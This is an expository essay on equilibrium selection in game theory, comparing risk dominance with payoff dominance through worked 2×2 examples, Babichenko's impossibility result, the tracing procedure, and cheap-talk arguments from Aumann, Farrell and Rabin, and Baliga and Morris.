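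This is compatible with Morris and Ui's example. Multiplying the third row by 100 turns the game with x = y = 1 into the one with y = 100, and it happens to preserve best replies there. But in a game where strategy 3 always yields 1 and strategies 1 and 2 always yield 2, the same operation would make strategy 3 the best instead of the worst. The only entry-by-entry changes that preserve best replies in every game are therefore rescaling all of a player's payoffs by the same positive factor and adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's strategy.

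Tewolde and Conitzer show that with three or more players who randomise independently, deciding whether two games have the same best replies is co-NP-hard. This means no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their proof takes a game and one strategy of player 1, then makes a second game by lowering that strategy's payoffs below every other payoff in the table, so that it is never a best reply. The two games have the same best replies exactly when the strategy was never a best reply in the original game. Checking this is hard because the payoffs can encode a difficult search problem about networks. It becomes easy if the opponents can coordinate their randomisation, or if there is only one opponent.

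This result does not make best-reply invariance impractical, because a rule that uses only best replies satisfies the axiom without anyone testing whether two games are equivalent. The difficulty affects people who want to transfer a known solution from one game to another that looks different.

### Deriving risk dominance

Harsanyi and Selten derive risk dominance from its axioms in section 3.9 of their book, and van Damme outlines the proof in three observations. The argument turns any 2×2 game with two strict equilibria into a simple one with the same best replies, then solves the simple game using the other axioms.

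Opponent-dependent shifts can make the game diagonal. Where player 2 chooses a, we subtract from both of player 1's payoffs what she would get by choosing b. Where he chooses b, we subtract what she would get by choosing a. This leaves her with d₁(a) at (a, a), d₁(b) at (b, b), and 0 when the players choose differently. After we do the same for player 2, each payoff on the diagonal is a deviation loss.

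**Rescale each player.** Divide player 1's payoffs by d₁(b) and player 2's by d₂(a). With k = d₁(a)/d₁(b) and m = d₂(b)/d₂(a), the game becomes:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | k, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 1, m |

By best-reply invariance, the comparison between (a, a) and (b, b) must come out the same way here as in the original game.

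If k = m, swapping the players and the names a and b together leaves the table unchanged. By isomorphism invariance, the two pure equilibria are then tied, so a rule that must choose one equilibrium has to choose the mixed one.

Payoff monotonicity settles the cases where k and m differ. If k is greater than m, we start from the tied game in which both numbers equal m and raise player 1's payoff at (a, a) from m to k, which makes (a, a) risk-dominant. If k is less than m, we start from the tied game in which both numbers equal k and raise player 2's payoff at (b, b) from k to m, which makes (b, b) risk-dominant.

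Since k > m means d₁(a)/d₁(b) > d₂(b)/d₂(a), the conclusion is that (a, a) risk-dominates (b, b) exactly when

d₁(a) · d₂(a) > d₁(b) · d₂(b).

Comparing these products also satisfies all the axioms, so the axioms are consistent. Adding an amount to a player's payoffs that depends only on the opponent's strategy leaves deviation losses unchanged. Rescaling one player's payoffs multiplies both products by the same number, and renaming players or strategies only renames the answer. Raising a payoff at one equilibrium increases that equilibrium's product and leaves the other product unchanged.

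In G(0), the shifts produce a game where each player gets 1 at (a, a), 2 at (b, b) and 0 otherwise. We start from the tied game with k = 1/2 in both places and raise player 2's payoff at (b, b) to m = 2. This makes (b, b) risk-dominant, because the product of the players' deviation losses is 2 × 2 = 4 there and 1 × 1 = 1 at (a, a). The same calculation applies to every G(c), because c does not affect the deviation losses.

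None of the three axioms is redundant. A rule that always picks (a, a) satisfies best-reply invariance and payoff monotonicity but violates isomorphism invariance, because it depends on the names of the strategies. A rule that picks the equilibrium with the *smaller* product, and the mixed equilibrium in a tie, satisfies both invariance axioms but violates monotonicity. Harsanyi and Selten's own solution, which puts payoff dominance first, satisfies isomorphism invariance and monotonicity in these games but violates best-reply invariance.

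Equivalently, (a, a) is risk-dominant exactly when the thresholds r₁ and r₂ sum to less than 1. Suppose the players get 10 and 1 at (a, a), 2 and 4 at (b, b), and 0 otherwise. Player 1 is willing to play a if she is at least 1/6 sure that player 2 will, so r₁ = 1/6. Player 2 has to be at least 4/5 sure of player 1, so r₂ = 4/5. The sum is 29/30, so (a, a) is risk-dominant. The products of the deviation losses, 10 for (a, a) and 8 for (b, b), give the same answer. In G(0) the thresholds sum to 4/3, so (b, b) is risk-dominant.

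Van Damme also describes a geometric version, in which each pair of beliefs is a point in a unit square. In G(0), a is the best reply for both players on 1/9 of the square, b is the best reply for both on 4/9, and the players' best replies differ on the remaining 4/9. Of the two equilibria, the risk-dominant one always has the larger area.

In a game where everyone gets 0 unless all choose the same option, the deviation losses are the payoffs, so with two options the rule picks the one with the larger product of payoffs. Nash's bargaining solution has the same form. Van Damme describes the wish to reproduce this product as an important guide for Harsanyi and Selten when they developed their theory. The rule therefore agrees with Nash's solution partly by design, and the agreement gives little independent support to the axioms.

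### Extending the comparison with the tracing procedure

The theorem covers only 2×2 games. To compare two equilibria of a larger game, Harsanyi and Selten modelled how players who are unsure which of the two applies might come to agree on one.

Each player begins by assuming that the others already know which equilibrium is the solution. She assigns some probability z to the first equilibrium and 1 − z to the second, and chooses a best reply to that mixture. The others do not know her z, so they treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In G(0), a player chooses a if she assigns more than 2/3 to (a, a), so each player initially expects the other to choose a with probability 1/3.

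The *tracing procedure* then adjusts these expectations by raising a weight t from 0 to 1. At each value of t, a player's belief gives weight 1 − t to the initial expectations and weight t to what the others currently plan to do, and each player's plan must be a best reply to their belief. The procedure follows a continuous path of such plans to t = 1, where they form an equilibrium of the original game. This equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, provided it is one of the two under comparison. In G(0), an expectation of 1/3 makes b the best reply for both players at t = 0. Giving more weight to the other player's plan to choose b only strengthens the case for b, so the path ends at (b, b), as the theorem requires.

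The adjustment matters when the players start with conflicting plans. Suppose that in G(0) player 1 initially expects a from player 2 with probability 0.8, while player 2 expects a from her with probability 0.5. At the start she plans a and he plans b. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's plan and so has more reason to switch. By van Damme's formulas, she would switch to b at t = 1/6 and he would switch to a at t = 1/3. She switches first, so the path ends at (b, b). If the initial probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, he would switch first, at t = 1/6, and the path would end at (a, a).

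With 1 and 0.5, both would switch at t = 1/3, and the path branches towards all three equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten therefore added a logarithmic term to the payoffs that favours mixed strategies and picks out a single branch, which here leads to the mixed equilibrium. Their argument that this version always works had gaps. Van Damme reports that Schanuel and colleagues repaired them in 1991. They also showed that the version without the logarithmic term gives a definite answer for almost all initial expectations.

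Without the logarithmic term, the procedure uses only best replies, both to form the initial expectations and to adjust them, so it satisfies best-reply invariance in larger games too. But no set of axioms like those for 2×2 games supports its other parts, such as the assumption that all values of z are equally likely.

How the procedure treats several opponents is particularly open to dispute. Van Damme considers a stag hunt with n players, in which a player who chooses a gets 1 if everyone does and 0 otherwise, while a player who chooses b always gets s, which is between 0 and 1. A player who assigns probability z to everyone else choosing a will choose it herself if z is greater than s. Everyone therefore initially expects each other player to choose a with probability 1 − s. These choices are independent, so all n − 1 others choose a with probability (1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹, and the procedure selects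 a if this is greater than s. That means s must be below 1/2 with two players, about 0.38 with three, and about 0.18 with ten.

The player forming a belief treats her opponents as acting in unison, since they all know the solution, but the procedure then treats their choices as independent. Güth objected in 1985 that the belief that opponents act in unison can represent a strategic situation poorly, and proposed a separate, independent z for each opponent.

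Pairwise comparisons of this sort can also run in a circle. Van Damme cites an example from Harsanyi and Selten's book, and a game with three strategies is enough to see why. Again the table shows the payoffs of the player who chooses the row:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Play B** | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Play C** | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Both players choosing A, both choosing B and both choosing C are strict equilibria, and each player gets 4 in any of them. If players expect only A or B, C is never a best reply because A always gives a higher payoff, so A and B can be compared in a 2×2 game. A player who switches alone from A to B loses 4, and one who switches alone from B to A loses 2. The products of the two players' losses are 16 and 4, so A risk-dominates B. The same calculation shows that B risk-dominates C and C risk-dominates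 A.

Each pair forms a 2×2 game that the theorem decides, so any relation that agrees with the theorem on all three pairs has the same cycle. The cycle therefore doesn't depend on the details of the tracing procedure. The whole game still has a clear solution, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the table unchanged. Isomorphism invariance then requires both players to choose each strategy with probability 1/3, which gives each of them an expected payoff of 2.

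Güth and Kalkofen proposed in 1989 to replace risk dominance with a transitive relation based on each player's *resistance*, the largest probability the player can assign to the others switching to a rival equilibrium and still stay with the current one. There are several ways to combine players' resistances into one measure, and van Damme reports that the choice between them can change the solution.

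## Why can no rule satisfy both best-reply invariance and payoff dominance?

In the family G(c), each player loses c whenever the other player chooses a. This loss doesn't change either player's best replies, so best-reply invariance requires the same solution for every game in the family. Payoff dominance requires (a, a) when c is below 2 and (b, b) when c is above 2, so no selection rule can satisfy both axioms.

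### The proof

Three members of the family show the pattern:

| G(0) | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

| G(1.5) | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0, 1.5 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

| G(3) | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
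| **Player 1 plays a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each step down the page lowers player 1's payoffs by 1.5 in the left-hand column, where player 2 chooses a, and player 2's payoffs by 1.5 in the top row. These shifts don't change the best replies, so all three games have the same equilibria: (a, a), (b, b) and the mixed one.

Each player gets 4 − c at (a, a), 2 at (b, b), and two-thirds of 4 − c at the mixed equilibrium. Both players therefore do best at (a, a) if c is below 2 and at (b, b) if c is above 2. When c is exactly 2, the two pure equilibria give the same payoffs and payoff dominance does not apply.

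Suppose some selection rule satisfies both axioms. By payoff dominance, it chooses (a, a) in G(0) and (b, b) in G(3). By best-reply invariance, it chooses the same equilibrium in both games. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists.

The derivation of risk dominance already used G(3), as the simple game with the same best replies as G(0). An advocate of payoff dominance can therefore object to the first step of that derivation. That step replaces a game in which both players prefer (a, a) with one in which both prefer (b, b), on the assumption that the difference is irrelevant.

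A rule that satisfies best-reply invariance has to choose the same one of the three equilibria in every game in the family, and there is no limit to how much payoff the players can lose as a result. Risk dominance always selects (b, b). In G(−96), where each player receives a bonus of 96 whenever the other chooses a, each player gets 2 under this rule but would get 100 at (a, a). A rule that always selects (a, a) can do just as badly. In G(103), it gives each player −99, while (b, b) would give them 2.

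The solution to G(−96) looks less strange from one player's position, because choosing a rather than b gains that player only 1 even if the other chooses a. But if both players choose b for this reason, each ends up 98 worse off than at (a, a).

### The same conflict in other games

The argument doesn't depend on any special feature of G(c). Babichenko (2014), in *Axiomatic Approach to Solutions of Games*, proves a version for any number of players. He takes a game with payoffs between −1 and 1 and two strict equilibria, s and t. He then adds 3 to each player's payoff whenever all the others play their part in s. Every player then gets at least 2 at s. If only one player deviates from s, that player keeps the bonus but gets less in total, because s is strict. A player loses the bonus if anyone else deviates, and then gets at most 1. So s gives every player more than any other outcome, and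 any rule that follows the players' shared preference must choose it.

The same construction with t in place of s makes t best for everyone. Both new games differ from the original only by payoff shifts that depend on what a player's opponents do, so a rule that ignores such shifts must give all three games the same solution. To satisfy payoff dominance as well, it would have to choose both s and t.

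Babichenko's condition on payoffs is weaker than payoff dominance. It applies only if one outcome gives every player more than all other outcomes, including those that are not equilibria. In 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, the two conditions are equivalent. If player 1 prefers (a, a) to (b, b), then (a, a) is her best outcome, since switching alone from either equilibrium gives her less than staying. The same goes for player 2. In larger games, a third pair of strategies may be better for both players than any equilibrium, even though each would want to deviate from it, as with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Payoff dominance still ranks the equilibria of such a game, but Babichenko's condition does not apply. His result therefore shows that the conflict remains even if a rule has to follow the players' shared preference only when one outcome is best for everyone.

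According to Babichenko, most models of equilibrium selection that game theorists have studied are unaffected by changes to a player's payoffs that depend only on the opponents' actions. Each of these models must therefore select an inferior equilibrium in some game where one outcome is best for everybody.

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses two games from the family, one with c below 2 and one with c above 2, which can be as close together as G(1.99) and G(2.01). For the proof to work, both axioms must apply to both games, and the rule must give a single answer for each.

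The proof does not use isomorphism invariance. The games G(c) are symmetric, but the proof does not depend on that. If player 1 paid a fine of 3 and player 2 a fine of 2.5, (a, a) would give them 1 and 1.5, and (b, b) would still be better for both. The proof also does not use payoff monotonicity, which the derivation of risk dominance needs, or the consistency axioms, which connect a game to its parts. Giving up any of these axioms therefore does not avoid the contradiction. Even best-reply invariance is stronger than the proof needs. G(0) and G(3) differ only by a shift in each player's payoffs that depends on the opponent's strategy, so the weaker axiom that covers only rescaling and such shifts leads to the same contradiction.

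The conflict depends on requiring the rule to give a single answer, but dropping that requirement helps little. Suppose a rule may select several solutions and need only include any outcome that is best for every player. Babichenko shows that if such a rule ignores opponent-dependent shifts, it must include every pure equilibrium of every game. The proof uses the same construction. A suitable bonus makes any pure equilibrium best for everyone, so the rule must include it in the game with the bonus, and hence in the original game. In G(0), the rule selects both (a, a) and (b, b), so the players still do not know which to play.

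Babichenko then adds the condition that a solution must give each player at least as much as she can guarantee herself with a pure strategy. This excludes all pure outcomes that are not equilibria. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0, player 1 can guarantee herself 1 by defecting and gets 2 from mutual cooperation, so the condition alone does not exclude mutual cooperation. But we can subtract 3 from her payoff whenever player 2 cooperates and 1 whenever he defects. Defecting then always gives her 0 and cooperating always gives her −1, so mutual cooperation gives her less than she can guarantee. It is therefore not a solution of the shifted game or, by best-reply invariance, of the original one.

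Together, the three conditions leave exactly the set of pure equilibria. Voorneveld (2019), in *An axiomatization of the Nash equilibrium concept*, characterises Nash equilibrium with three similar properties. Brandl and Brandt (2024), in *An axiomatic characterization of Nash equilibrium*, use quite different axioms and show that every refinement of Nash equilibrium violates at least one of them. A theorist can thus keep both best-reply invariance and a mild respect for shared preferences, but only by accepting several equilibria instead of selecting one.

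### Rows, columns and units

Payoff dominance does not conflict with every change that preserves best replies. Suppose we multiply player 1's payoffs by a positive number w and add a constant k. The difference between her payoffs at the two pure equilibria becomes

w · (payoff at (a, a) − payoff at (b, b)),

because the constant cancels. The sign stays the same, so she still prefers the same equilibrium. Player 2's payoffs may have a different multiplier and a different constant, and the same reasoning applies to him. No positive linear transformation can therefore change which equilibrium payoff-dominates. The axiom is compatible with isomorphism invariance, as Harsanyi and Selten's solution requires.

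If we instead add q(a) to player 1's payoffs when player 2 chooses a and q(b) when he chooses b, her best replies don't change. They depend only on comparisons within a column of the table, where both of her payoffs change by the same amount. But payoff dominance compares cells in different columns, so the difference between her payoffs at the two equilibria changes by q(a) − q(b). That can be any number, so adding these amounts can reverse her preference between the equilibria.

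In a 2×2 game with two strict equilibria, a player's best replies therefore don't determine which equilibrium she prefers. In the earlier game, the players get 10 and 1 at (a, a), 2 and 4 at (b, b), and 0 otherwise. Risk dominance selects (a, a), but neither equilibrium is better for both players. If player 1 receives a bonus of 9 whenever player 2 chooses b, the equilibria give (10, 1) and (11, 4), so (b, b) payoff-dominates. If player 2 instead receives a bonus of 4 whenever player 1 chooses a, the equilibria give (10, 5) and (2, 4), so (a, a) payoff-dominates. Neither bonus changes the best replies, so a best-reply-invariant rule must violate payoff dominance in one of the two games. Such bonuses exist for every combination of thresholds, so the conflict arises for every best-reply correspondence in this class of games.

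### Weaker versions of the axioms

One compromise is to compare equilibria by best replies first and use payoffs only to break ties. The rule selects the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses. If the products are equal and one equilibrium is better for both players, it selects that one.

This rule still violates best-reply invariance. Consider a symmetric game in which b always pays 1, while a pays 2 if the other player also chooses a and 0 otherwise. The deviation losses are 1 at both pure equilibria, so the products tie, and the tie-breaker selects (a, a) because it gives each player 2 rather than 1. Now let each player pay a fine of 2 whenever the other chooses a. The fine doesn't change the best replies, but each player now gets 0 at (a, a) and 1 at (b, b), so the tie-breaker selects (b, b).

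No other tie-breaker that uses payoffs in this way could avoid the problem, because a shift that preserves best replies also preserves the tie. With a fine of 1 instead of 2, the players get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, so isomorphism invariance requires the mixed equilibrium. Best-reply invariance then requires it in the other two games. In the game without fines, the mixed equilibrium gives each player 1, half of what each gets at (a, a).

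The violations occur only when the products tie, which happens exactly when the thresholds r₁ and r₂ add up to 1. If we drew the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, a tie would have probability zero. Someone who finds best-reply invariance convincing may therefore consider the tie-breaker a minor concession. But the tie-breaker does equally little for payoff dominance. In G(0), the products are 1 and 4, so there is no tie and the rule selects (b, b).

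We could also require payoff dominance only where the better equilibrium has the larger product. Risk dominance already satisfies this weaker axiom, so the axiom adds nothing.

Harsanyi and Selten's solution makes the opposite compromise in 2×2 games with two strict equilibria. It satisfies payoff dominance in all of these games, but best-reply invariance only among those in which neither equilibrium is better for both players. This restricted invariance axiom is still enough to yield risk dominance in those games. Shifting each player's payoffs by amounts that depend only on the opponent's action can always make player 1 prefer (a, a) and player 2 prefer (b, b), and the earlier derivation works from there without using a game in which both players prefer the same equilibrium.

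These requirements are consistent, but they make the solution depend on payments that affect nobody's incentives. Suppose that in G(0) only player 1 is fined, that she pays when player 2 chooses a, and that the fine rises from 1.9 to 2.1. Her payoff at (a, a) falls from 2.1 to 1.9, below the 2 she gets at (b, b). Because (a, a) is no longer better for both players, risk dominance now determines the solution, which moves to (b, b). Player 2's payoff falls from 4 to 2, although he pays no fine.

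The size of the players' gain doesn't affect the solution either. In G(1.99), each player gets 2.01 at (a, a) and 2 at (b, b). Harsanyi and Selten's solution is still (a, a), although the gain is only 0.01 and a player who chooses a gets nothing if the other chooses b.

The restriction is also hard to reconcile with the argument for best-reply invariance, which was that a maximiser who has formed a belief needs to compare only her own strategies. This is as true in G(0) as in a game where the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. A defender of the restricted axiom has to hold that the players' preferences between equilibria affect what they expect of each other when those preferences agree, but not when they conflict. This view is not unreasonable, but it is about expectations and needs its own defence.

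### When a failure to agree costs both sides the same

How often the axioms conflict depends on the kind of game. Bargaining is a useful test because Harsanyi and Selten had it in mind when they developed their theory.

Suppose two parties each name one of several possible agreements. If they name the same one, it takes effect. If not, each party gets a fixed fallback payoff. Game theorists call this a *unanimity game*. If we measure payoffs as gains over the fallback, both parties get zero from a mismatch, and every agreement that benefits both is a strict equilibrium. Each party's deviation loss at that equilibrium is then its gain from the agreement.

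In such a game, payoff dominance and the product rule never conflict. If one agreement gives every party more than another does, its product of gains is also larger, because multiplying larger positive numbers gives a larger result. With two parties, for instance, an agreement worth 6 and 5 has a product of 30, and one worth 4 and 4 has a product of 16. Van Damme confirms that Harsanyi and Selten's solution of a unanimity game is the agreement with the largest product, provided that only one agreement has it.

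The axioms are compatible in unanimity games because best replies show which agreement each party prefers. If party 1 gains x from one agreement and y from another, and expects the other party to name one of the two, she will name the first only if she assigns it a probability of at least y/(x + y). This threshold is less than 1/2 exactly when x is greater than y. Two unanimity games with the same best replies therefore have the same payoff-dominant agreement, if they have one. Adding an amount to a party's payoffs that depends only on what the other party names could reverse the ranking without changing best replies, but the payoff from a mismatch would then also depend on what the other party named, so the result would no longer be a unanimity game.

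The axioms also cannot conflict if all the possible agreements are efficient, meaning that any agreement better for one party is worse for the other. For example, when two parties divide a fixed sum of 10, giving one more leaves the other with less. Payoff dominance therefore does not favor any division over another, and the product rule selects the equal split, since 5 × 5 is more than 7 × 3 or 6 × 4.

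The same is true of many economic games outside bargaining. Van Damme reports that Selten and Güth applied the theory in 1982 to firms that decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. Suppose a firm earns 10 if it enters alone and 4 if two firms enter, and that entry costs the first firm 5 and the second firm 7. In one equilibrium only the first firm enters, for a profit of 5, and in the other only the second enters, for a profit of 3. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it enters, so payoff dominance does not apply. The product of the deviation losses is 5 × 3 = 15 in the first equilibrium and 1 × 3 = 3 in the second, which favours entry by the firm with the lower cost. This agrees with Selten and Güth's general result that the firms with the lowest costs enter, until entry stops being profitable. Van Damme also notes that he and Güth did not need payoff dominance to solve a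 simple model of job-market signalling, in which workers may use education to show employers that they are productive.

### When it favours the cautious side

Now suppose that a party's payoff after a mismatch depends on what it prepared for. In the game G(0), two companies could sign an ambitious contract (a) or a standard one (b), and each must prepare for one of them before knowing what the other has done. If both prepare for the ambitious contract, each gets 4. If both prepare for the standard contract, each gets 2. If only one prepares for the ambitious contract, its preparations are wasted and it gets 0, while the other serves ordinary customers without competition and gets 3.

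The general condition is simple when the companies are in the same position. Let the ambitious contract be worth A to each and the standard one B, with A greater than B. After a mismatch, let the cautious company get f and the ambitious one e. The deviation losses are A − f at the ambitious contract and B − e at the standard one, so risk dominance selects the standard contract if

f − e > A − B.

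The axioms conflict when the cautious company's advantage after a mismatch exceeds what the ambitious contract would add, as in G(0), where the advantage is 3 and the ambitious contract adds 2. In a unanimity game f and e are equal, so the advantage is zero and the condition never holds.

The companies could remove the clash by agreeing that, after a mismatch, the company that prepared for the standard contract pays a fee t to the one that prepared for the ambitious contract. The payoffs after a mismatch become 3 − t and t, and the advantage of caution falls to 3 − 2t. If t is above 0.5, this advantage is less than 2, and risk dominance also selects the ambitious contract. At t = 0.6, the deviation losses are 1.6 at the ambitious contract and 1.4 at the standard one. The fee changes best replies because it depends on the payer's own choice. A tax that a company pays whenever its *partner*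 prepares for the ambitious contract changes no best replies, so it can alter the solution only under a rule that compares the equilibria by their payoffs.

With more than two parties, the gap between the axioms usually widens. Take the earlier stag hunt with n players and read it as an ambitious contract, which pays each party 1 if all prepare for it and nothing otherwise, against a sure s for staying out. Payoff dominance selects the ambitious contract for every such s. Van Damme and Carlsson compare several rules that use only what a party gains or loses by switching, so that opponent-dependent shifts do not affect them. Güth proposed one of these in 1990, which simply picks the equilibrium with the largest product of deviation losses. The table gives the value of s below which each rule selects the ambitious contract:

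| Number of parties | Largest product of deviation losses | Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Güth and Kalkofen's resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

The rules agree for two parties, as they do in all unanimity games, but diverge for more because they make different assumptions about how far the other parties will act together. Van Damme and Carlsson find it somewhat counterintuitive that the number of parties makes no difference to the largest product, and Güth himself conceded that the product may miss part of the strategic situation. If ten parties could each get 1 together or 0.4 alone, payoff dominance and the largest product both favour the ambitious contract, whereas risk dominance and resistance both favour staying out. Resistance depends on whether a party would still prepare if each of the others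 were equally likely to prepare or not, in which case all nine others would prepare only once in 512 cases.

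## Why did Harsanyi and Selten keep payoff dominance, and does their case hold?

Harsanyi and Selten discuss a stag hunt like G(0) at length in their book. They defend their choice of (a, a) by appealing to what rational players can expect of one another. In the book's postscript they answer an objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann, but that objection led Harsanyi to give up the axiom in 1995.

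### Trust between rational players

Van Damme describes risk dominance as a criterion of strictly individual rationality, in which each player weighs only her own risks. Payoff dominance relies on the assumption that rational players can also count on *collective rationality*. In G(0), each player would choose a if she could trust the other to do so, and both would like that trust to exist. Harsanyi and Selten assume in their theory that it does.

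*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first because they held that risk matters only when players are unsure what the others will do. They thought that if one equilibrium is best for everybody, it is obvious what to do and no uncertainty remains. A player who is certain that the other will choose a gets 4 from a and 3 from b, and it no longer matters that a gives 0 against b.

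But that certainty comes from sharing a theory, and a theory that selects (b, b) would provide it too. If both players know that all rational people follow that theory, player 1 is certain that player 2 will choose b, and b is her best reply. So the argument gives a player who doesn't yet know which theory the other follows no reason to expect a. It does give someone choosing one theory for both players a reason to choose the one that selects (a, a), since each player then gets 4 instead of 2. It is harder to settle whether this is a requirement of rationality or only a wish about which theory people should share.

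Collective rationality also needs limits. In 1959 Aumann proposed the *strong equilibrium*, in which no group of players can deviate together to the benefit of all its members. The prisoner's dilemma has none, because both players gain by moving together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and in every other outcome a cooperating player gains by defecting. Payoff dominance avoids this problem by ranking only equilibria, but it leaves open which group is supposed to be rational.

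Van Damme gives a game with three players. Player 3 first decides whether to stop, in which case everyone gets 1, or to go on. If he goes on, players 1 and 2 play the following game, in which the third number is player 3's payoff:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, player 3 goes on and the others play (a, a). All three prefer it to any equilibrium in which player 3 stops. But once player 3 has gone on, he has no influence, and players 1 and 2 both prefer (b, b). If he foresees this, he stops, and everyone gets 1 instead of 2. Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives the same result because of subgame consistency. The three players can't rely on their collective rationality here because players 1 and 2 can rely on theirs as a pair.

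### Aumann's objection

One might expect the players of G(0) to gain the missing trust by talking beforehand, even if they cannot make binding promises. If they agree on (a, a), neither has a reason to break the agreement as long as the other keeps it, because (a, a) is an equilibrium.

Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that such an agreement may be worthless. If the other player chooses a instead of b, a player who intends to play a gets 4 rather than 0, and one who intends to play b gets 3 rather than 2. Each player therefore wants the other to choose a, whatever he plans to play himself, and will say whatever encourages it. When player 1 says "I will play a", player 2 learns only that player 1 wants him to choose a, which he already knew from the payoff table.

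Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, point out that a speaker who doubts she will be believed has a reason to lie. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will believe her announcement and act on it with probability q, and will otherwise ignore it and choose b. If she announces a, playing a gives her an expected payoff of 4q, and playing b gives her 3q + 2(1 − q), which is 2 + q. If she announces b and plays it, she gets 2. She does best to announce a whenever q is positive, but she will play a only if q is above 2/3, so player 2 can't tell from the announcement whether she will play a.

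Harsanyi and Selten accepted the point. In their postscript, which van Damme quotes, they conclude that free communication may not help by itself, and that players can't be expected to implement the axiom unless from the start "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using". Anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality must therefore include it in the definition. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten regarded this solution as unsatisfactory and temporary.

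The answer is consistent, but it leaves payoff dominance as an axiom that no longer follows from anything else the players know about each other. Best-reply invariance is in a similar position, because its defence assumed that player 1 can infer nothing about what player 2 will do from player 2's preference for an equilibrium.

### When a promise can be believed

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a statement about what the speaker will do. It is *self-committing* if a speaker who expects to be believed has an incentive to carry it out. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants to be believed when, and only when, it is true. "I will play a" is self-committing in G(0), because (a, a) is an equilibrium, but it isn't self-signalling. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither.

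Fines on the other player's choice, as in G(c), do not affect the first property but can change the second. A player who intends b gets 3 − c if the other chooses a and 2 if the other chooses b, so she wants the other to choose a only if c is below 1. A player who intends a gets 4 − c and 0 in the same two cases, so she wants the other to choose a only if c is below 4.

| Fine | A player who intends a wants the other to play | A player who intends b wants the other to play | Payoff dominance | Risk dominance |
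|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | a | a | (a, a) | (b, b) |
| Between 1 and 2 | a | b | (a, a) | (b, b) |
| Between 2 and 4 | a | b | (b, b) | (b, b) |
| Above 4 | b | b | (b, b) | (b, b) |

Aumann's objection to promises of a applies only in the first row. In G(1.5), a player who chooses b gets 1.5 if the other chooses a and 2 if the other chooses b, so she would lose 0.5 by falsely promising a and persuading the other to choose it. With the same doubts as before, she expects 2.5q from announcing a and playing it, 2 − 0.5q from announcing a and playing b, and 2 from announcing b and playing it. Lying is never her best choice, so she announces a only if q is above 0.8 and she will play it, which gives player 2 good reason to believe her. Yet G(1.5) has the same best replies as G(0), and payoff dominance and risk dominance still select different equilibria in it.

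The last row of the table shows that the objection has little to do with the merits of an equilibrium. In G(5), both criteria select (b, b), but promises to play b are now the ones that convey nothing, because each player wants the other to choose b whatever she intends to play herself.

An advocate of best-reply invariance therefore can't use Aumann's argument as a general case against payoff dominance, because it depends on comparing a player's payoffs across the other player's choices, and such comparisons are irrelevant under best-reply invariance. But one can consistently accept both. Once the players can talk, player 1's announcement may affect player 2's choice, and therefore whether player 1 pays the fine. The fine is then no longer an opponent-dependent shift. Best-reply invariance allows G(0) and G(1.5) to have different solutions if the players talk first, but requires the same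 solution if they choose in silence.

Misyak and Chater's theory of *virtual bargaining* proposes that when people cannot talk, they ask what they would agree on if they could negotiate, and then play their part. Gold and Colman object that a bargain nobody has made gives the players no rational grounds to expect one another to keep it. They compare it to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's remark that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A second difficulty, from the calculations above, is that even a real conversation gives player 2 little reason to believe a promise in G(0).

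### Talk between players who know different things

Ordinary equilibrium analysis allows players in these games either to believe a promise or to ignore it, so credibility is a matter of intuition. Baliga and Morris found a setting where equilibrium analysis decides the question. Two firms choose whether to invest. Investing costs 90 and returns 100 to each firm if both invest, and nothing otherwise. Each firm also receives a spillover x, which may be negative, whenever the other firm invests, regardless of its own choice. This spillover is an opponent-dependent shift, like the fines in G(c).

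Firm 1's cost is 90 with probability 4/5 and 110 with probability 1/5, and only firm 1 knows which. With a cost of 110 it will never invest. Firm 2's expected payoff from investing is therefore at most 4/5 × 10 − 1/5 × 90 = −10, so it does not invest, and neither does firm 1. Baliga and Morris call the value of x "strategically irrelevant" because it does not change this outcome.

Now suppose firm 1 announces its cost first. If x is −1, there is an equilibrium in which it tells the truth and both firms invest when the cost is 90. If its cost is 110, firm 1 has no reason to lie, because it would lose 1 by persuading firm 2 to invest. If x is 1, firm 1 with a cost of 110 would gain 1 by claiming to have low costs, so firm 2 can't believe that claim, and no equilibrium involves investment. Raising x from −1 to 1 therefore rules out joint investment in equilibrium, even though it increases what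 each firm would get from joint investment from 9 to 11.

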